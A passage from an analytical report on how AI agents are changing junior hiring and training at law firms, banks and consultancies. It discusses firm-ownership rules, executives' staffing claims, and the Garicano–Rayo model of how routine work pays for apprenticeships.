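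Investors have backed the idea with very different amounts of money. Norm Ai, the New York company behind the law firm Norm Law, reached a valuation of $1.2 billion in July 2026 (Thomson, *Norm Ai’s $1.2B Legal AI Gambit*, 2026), though a valuation reflects what investors expect rather than how much work clients have moved. Norm Law opened a Washington office soon afterwards (LawFuel, *AI Law Firm Norm Law Opens DC Office*, 2026). Falcon, a Belgian firm that wants to end hourly billing, raised €1.5 million (LawFuel, *Law Firm Startup Falcon Raises Money To ‘Bury the Billable Hour’*, 2026), enough to pay the four associates in the example for about a year.

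### Who may own a law firm or give legal advice

Ownership rules affect how this money reaches the legal market. Most states follow the American Bar Association's Model Rule 5.4, which bars nonlawyers from owning any part of a law firm and, with narrow exceptions, bars lawyers from splitting fees with them. An investor can buy shares in a software company that supplies a law firm, but in most states can't buy part of the firm.

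Arizona dropped its ban on non-lawyers owning law firms in 2021 and now licenses firms with outside owners. KPMG obtained a licence there in 2025. England and Wales allow outside ownership under the Legal Services Act 2007, so an AI company could own a law firm in London more easily than in New York.

Other rules limit who may give legal advice. American states reserve the practice of law for licensed lawyers, so an AI company can sell a contract-review tool to a law firm or legal department but would risk breaking the law by advising a client on a merger agreement in its own name. England reserves only certain activities, such as conducting lawsuits and transferring property, and anyone may review a contract for a fee. But legal advice privilege in England covers only advice from lawyers, so a client using a company without lawyers would lose that protection, which is a serious drawback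 in a sensitive acquisition.

### AI companies as consultants

Management consultants don't need a licence, and AI companies have entered that market more directly. Anthropic plans a European AI consultancy with Hg, a London private equity firm, according to Ward-Brennan. Anthropic is also setting up a venture with the investment firm Blackstone and others to sell AI tools to companies, and OpenAI has its own Deployment Company.

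Bain has invested in OpenAI's Deployment Company, according to the Miami Herald. In January 2026 McKinsey and Amazon's cloud business formed the Amazon McKinsey Group, which charges by results for transformation projects worth more than $1 billion, according to 李.

Schweizer doesn't regard Anthropic's venture as a competitor. He says AI companies want to get their models installed and used, while BCG redesigns how a client's departments work, and that there are too few people to do either. This is plausible as long as demand exceeds supply, but Anthropic is BCG's partner, so one would expect him to say this anyway.

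Moshtagi and Kapoor see more risk for consultancies. They divide consulting into analysis, judgement, coordination, credibility and accountability, and argue that AI is already very good at analysis. They think the large firms are safe only if they learn to install AI faster than AI companies learn to manage organisational change. One advantage of consultancies is that they can recommend any company's model, but Bain's stake in an OpenAI company and McKinsey's venture with Amazon make that neutrality harder to claim.

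Small consultancies may gain too. Pavanello (2026), in *Le crépuscule des géants du conseil*, argues that AI cuts the time small firms need to bill and lets them compete with the largest firms, which still have more expertise and credibility. A five-person firm can now produce analysis that used to take a team of fifteen. Boards that want a famous name behind an unpopular decision will probably keep hiring the largest firms.

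## Firms' own accounts of staffing and training

Hiring and fee data arrive late and rarely show what happens inside a team. Executives discuss staffing sooner and in more detail, but usually with investors, clients or recruits, and they describe plans more often than results.

### Banks

Debasish Patnaik of McKinsey said in June 2026 that banks were cutting junior analyst classes by up to two thirds, but he also gave reasons why they wouldn't stop hiring juniors. *Banks lay groundwork for mass workforce cuts as AI takes hold* (Short, 2026) quotes him as saying that senior judgement "cannot be manufactured laterally", so banks can't rely on hiring experienced people from one another. He added that banks find about 62 per cent of their AI talent in their junior classes. Cutting those classes by two thirds would shrink a bank's main source of AI staff, which makes it harder to believe that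 many banks have made cuts that deep.

The same figure appeared in 2024, when The New York Times reported that large banks were considering cutting analyst hiring by as much as two thirds (Lake, 2025, *Junior analysts, beware*). The newspaper's sources included people at Goldman Sachs and Morgan Stanley. Banks usually choose analysts a year or more before they start, so cuts decided in 2024 would have shown up by 2026. But in November 2026 Davies wrote that graduate hiring had not fallen across the industry. Most banks either dropped the idea or never had a firm plan. Patnaik went further than the newspaper's report by describing cuts already under way.

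Bank chiefs mostly agree that AI will remove jobs but do not say which ones. Jane Fraser of Citi said some jobs "will no longer be required". Bill Winters of Standard Chartered spoke of replacing "lower-value human capital" with investment, and later apologised.

In July 2026 Jamie Dimon, who runs JPMorgan, told analysts that AI had cut jobs by 30 to 40 per cent in some units (The Next Web, *Dimon says AI already eliminated 30 to 40 percent of jobs*). He said the bank had offered most of those workers other jobs (People Matters, *AI has cut staffing by up to 40% in parts of JPMorgan*). He also expects to hire more AI specialists and fewer bankers (Herrera, 2026, *JPMorgan poaches Nomura's international AI strategy chief*). The job-cut figures cover only selected units, so they are weak evidence about analysts in the investment bank.

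Dimon doesn't expect AI to raise JPMorgan's profit margins, because he thinks competition will force the bank to pass the savings on to customers. This seems more likely for loans and payments than for merger advice, where fees aren't based on hours worked. In October 2025 he estimated that the bank was spending about $2 billion a year on AI and getting about the same amount in benefits, including lower headcount (Fortune, 2025).

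Bank of America wants to keep its headcount flat while it uses AI to become more efficient. It was still due to take on 2,000 summer interns and 2,000 full-time recruits across eight lines of business in June 2026. The bank can do both by not replacing some older employees who leave.

Executives have reasons both to exaggerate AI's effect and to play it down. Investors like to hear about savings, while staff and politicians don't like to hear about lost jobs, as Winters found. Patnaik runs a business that advises companies on AI. Blaming AI can also make cuts that a bank would have made anyway sound better. Dimon said in May that companies may use AI to cover up hiring people they should never have hired. In Short's article, others doubt that AI was the real cause of many announced cuts.

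### Consultancies

In January, McKinsey's chief executive counted 20,000 AI agents alongside the firm's staff. That count doesn't measure how much consulting work the agents do, and creating an agent is far easier than hiring a consultant. At the pace they reached in July, Rogo and its clients could create that many agents in about eight weeks.

The Chinese business news service Yicai reports in *AI重塑咨询* (2026) that McKinsey has started testing graduates on how well they work with AI and that Deloitte has changed its job grades. PwC's US chief executive says the firm is hiring fewer junior consultants and accountants and more data scientists (Stan, *PwC is hiring fewer consultants as AI reshapes the job*, 2026).

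Other firms say they have maintained or increased junior hiring. Christoph Schweizer of BCG told The Wall Street Journal that the firm had not reduced its junior intake and was delighted with recruits who had grown used to AI, but he gave no intake figure. Capgemini, which sells consulting and technology services, increased its US university hiring tenfold, according to *Why One Consulting Giant Increased Graduate Hiring Tenfold* (Lorica, 2026), though the starting number may have been very small.

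All these firms sell help with AI, so they can benefit from reporting either job cuts or hiring. A consultancy that advises clients to replace routine work looks more convincing if it has done so itself, and one that speaks of "infinite need" for its AI services, as Schweizer does, looks more successful if it is hiring. The statements are most useful as evidence that firms in the same business have made different staffing choices, so cheaper analysis doesn't force all of them to cut jobs.

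### Law firms

The Australian firm MinterEllison told the Australian Financial Review in April 2026 that it was cutting its graduate intake, partly because AI was changing its business. That account is more believable than one that blames AI for everything, but it leaves AI's share of the cut unclear. MinterEllison is also a client of the legal AI company Legora (Neely 2026, *Legal AI raises US$550m as firms cut graduate intakes*). Axios reported that Clifford Chance cited AI when it cut jobs in 2025, but did not separate lawyers from support staff.

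Cooley, an American law firm, was recruiting for 14 technology posts at its new subsidiary, Cooley AI, in September 2026, according to LawFuel's *BigLaw Is Hiring Engineers While Cutting Junior Lawyers* (2026). The 200 largest American firms hired an average of about 37 graduates each in 2025, so 14 posts is a noticeable number but too few to replace a class of associates. A&O Shearman has developed agents with Harvey for its own lawyers and for sale to clients and other law firms. Selling them could bring in revenue that doesn't depend on associates' hours.

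### Why routine work pays for training

Garicano and Rayo's *Training in the Age of AI* (2025) models how firms could stop training juniors even if each firm acts sensibly. Trainees can't afford to buy the training, and they can't credibly promise to pay for it later because they are free to leave once trained. They pay instead by doing routine work for less than it is worth. This gives the firm a reason to teach slowly, since it loses this cheaper labor when the training ends.

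In a simplified version of the model with invented numbers, a fully trained lawyer produces work worth 100 a year, a trainee is unpaid, and both discount future income at 12.5 per cent a year.

1. A trainee who leaves early can earn whatever their knowledge is worth by then. To keep the trainee, the firm must hold back enough knowledge to make staying worthwhile. The most it can safely teach lets the trainee's output grow by 12.5 per cent a year, the same as the discount rate.
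2. Every year of the trainee's work is then worth the same in today's money. Over T years the firm gains T × 100 × e^(−0.125T), where e is Euler's number, about 2.718.
3. A longer apprenticeship gives the firm more years of work, but the trainee has to start at a lower level. The gain is largest when T is 1 / 0.125, or eight years, and the trainee starts at 100 / e, or about 37.

If agents can, at almost no cost, do all the work of someone at a given level of output, a trainee below that level adds nothing. The firm therefore has to start the trainee at the agents' level. Garicano and Rayo define the expertise leverage ratio as the trained person's output divided by the output at this starting point.

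| Output agents can match | Trained lawyer's output | Expertise leverage ratio | Length of training | Firm's gain in today's money |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 100 | – | 8.0 years | 294 |
| 25 | 100 | 4.00 | 8.0 years | 294 |
| 50 | 100 | 2.00 | 5.5 years | 277 |
| 80 | 100 | 1.25 | 1.8 years | 143 |
| 95 | 100 | 1.05 | 0.4 years | 39 |
| 80 | 200 | 2.50 | 7.3 years | 586 |

Agents that can produce 25 a year change nothing, because the trainee would have started at 37 anyway. Once agents can produce more than 37, the training gets shorter and the firm earns less from it. If recruiting and teaching a trainee costs 150, the firm stops hiring trainees when agents reach 80, even though a trained lawyer still produces 100 a year. The firm's earnings from training fall slowly at first and steeply later, so firms might get little warning.

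In the last case, agents also double what a trained lawyer can produce, so trainees have more to learn and the firm gains twice as much as before. Kellogg Insight's *Are Apprentices an Endangered Species?* (2026) describes this as a race between a rising floor and a rising ceiling. Garicano and Rayo prove that training is at least as profitable as before AI whenever the ratio exceeds e. A lower ratio doesn't always make training less profitable, as the last case shows.

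Real associates and analysts earn high salaries, so firms gain less from them than the model suggests. But the bargain in law may not be close to failing. If agents left a first-year associate in the hypothetical law firm only 500 hours to bill at $600, the firm would lose $100,000 that year after paying the associate $400,000. If the associate billed 1,260 hours in the second year, the firm would make $356,000 before other costs and recover the loss in under four months. The risk is greater if clients also refuse to pay for second-year associates, or if many associates leave early, as about half do within three years.

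The economist Gary Becker argued that firms spend too little on general skills because rivals can hire the people they train. *The AI Becker problem*, an essay by Garicano in Silicon Continent, explains that routine work used to solve this because juniors earned the firm money before they could leave. Without that work, a firm pays the full cost of training while its rivals get some of the benefit.

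Training could also get worse without any fall in junior hiring. *Automation, AI, and the Intergenerational Transmission of Knowledge* presents a model in which technology can change which experts juniors learn from, even if the number of entry-level jobs stays the same. A bank could hire as many analysts as before but teach them less if its best managing directors work directly with agents instead.

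### What could replace routine work

Law firms' most developed proposal is simulation. At Legalweek, a legal technology conference in New York in March 2026, Abdi Shayesteh described simulated depositions (sessions in which lawyers question a witness before trial) with AI feedback, according to Engelland. His company, AltaClaro, trains lawyers, so he has a commercial interest in the idea. A manager at the law firm Orrick saw another advantage in letting associates fail in private rather than in front of partners. Depositions are litigation work, so a simulated merger negotiation would be closer to what corporate lawyers do. There seems to be no published trial comparing associates who trained on simulations with those who learned on live matters.

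Some firms hope that juniors will do senior work earlier. A partner at Smith, Gambrell & Russell told the same conference that the real question was whether AI could let lawyers lead a trial in their tenth year instead of their twentieth. Banks are making a similar promise to analysts, who expect to lose only the drudgery and spend more time with clients. But partners and managing directors have to include juniors in this work, and clients may not want to pay for an extra person in the meeting.

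Juniors could also spend more of their time checking agents' work. *How AI Is Reconfiguring Work in India* outlines a career path for call centres in which new employees start by handling calls, then evaluate the quality of AI conversations, and later supervise operations. It is unclear whether firms will invest in such paths. Checking legal work also takes knowledge that lawyers used to gain by drafting, and a junior who has never written a due-diligence report is less likely to notice what is missing from one. Anthea Roberts and David Wilkins, in Harvard Center on the Legal Profession's *The training crisis*, treat subject expertise as the main limit on how well people can use AI.

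The Minnesota trial with Gemini offers some evidence that people can learn while using AI, but it covered only one afternoon's work, so it doesn't show how they would learn over the first five years of a career. In software engineering, *Who Will Become the Next Senior?* describes an organisation that sets aside small tasks for juniors and gradually gives them larger ones, and concludes that employers have to design such training deliberately. The example shows that a firm can protect learning time, but not that its juniors became better engineers.

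Routine work used to bring in the money these options require, so other proposals concern who should pay. Brookings, a Washington research institute, has published a plan for training modelled on doctors' residencies, in which firms that automate entry-level jobs would pay into a shared fund. This would give firms less reason to leave training to their rivals, but somebody would have to decide whether a bank with fewer analysts had automated their jobs, moved them abroad or cut them after a bad year. Singapore refunds up to 90 per cent of wage costs when firms provide certified training, according to Silicon Continent.

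Rayo would prefer universities to teach enough general principles that graduates are more useful than AI from their first day. That would save firms the cost of training them to the agents' level. But in the simplified model it would not lengthen the period in which trainees pay for the rest of their training, so it would solve only part of the problem.

### The case for hiring more juniors

A bank chief executive told Adams (2026, *Wall Street's AI strategy could destroy its leadership pipeline*) that he would hire twice as many analysts if AI made each one twice as productive. Adams agrees and argues that banks should use the extra capacity to pursue more clients. He coaches candidates for banking jobs, so he would benefit if banks took his advice.

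Twice as many analysts, each twice as productive, would produce four times as much work. If the price of that work halved, the price elasticity of demand would have to be 2 for clients to buy it all, and 1 to keep the number of analysts steady. Demand for due diligence could be elastic enough to absorb the extra work for a while. If lawyers now read one contract in four, clients who wanted every contract read would buy four times as much review, but then there would be no more contracts to read.

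Deal advice looks much less promising, because extra pitches lead few additional companies to seek a buyer. The chief executive's plan could therefore work for his bank but not for banking as a whole. Demand for help installing AI is growing quickly, which may explain why BCG and Capgemini are still hiring graduates, but that work needs different skills from a market-entry study.

Adams also cites PwC's 2026 AI Jobs Barometer, which covers 2.4 million entry-level jobs in the United States. The jobs most exposed to AI were seven times as likely as the least exposed to require skills once expected of senior staff, such as leadership. Openings for these more demanding roles grew by 35 per cent between 2019 and 2025, while other entry-level openings fell by 10 per cent. Most of that period was before capable agents were available. Entry-level jobs that require leadership may go to people with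 experience, in which case their growth doesn't help new graduates.

Executives may not hire more juniors even where doing so would pay off. Adams points out that a chief executive who replaces analysts in 2027 may be gone by 2037, when the bank runs short of senior bankers. Uncertainty about AI also makes distant benefits look less valuable. Suppose training an analyst costs $250,000 and gives the bank an extra $1 million in ten years. That gain is worth about $386,000 today at a discount rate of 10 per cent, which justifies hiring the analyst, but only about $162,000 at 20 per cent, which does not.
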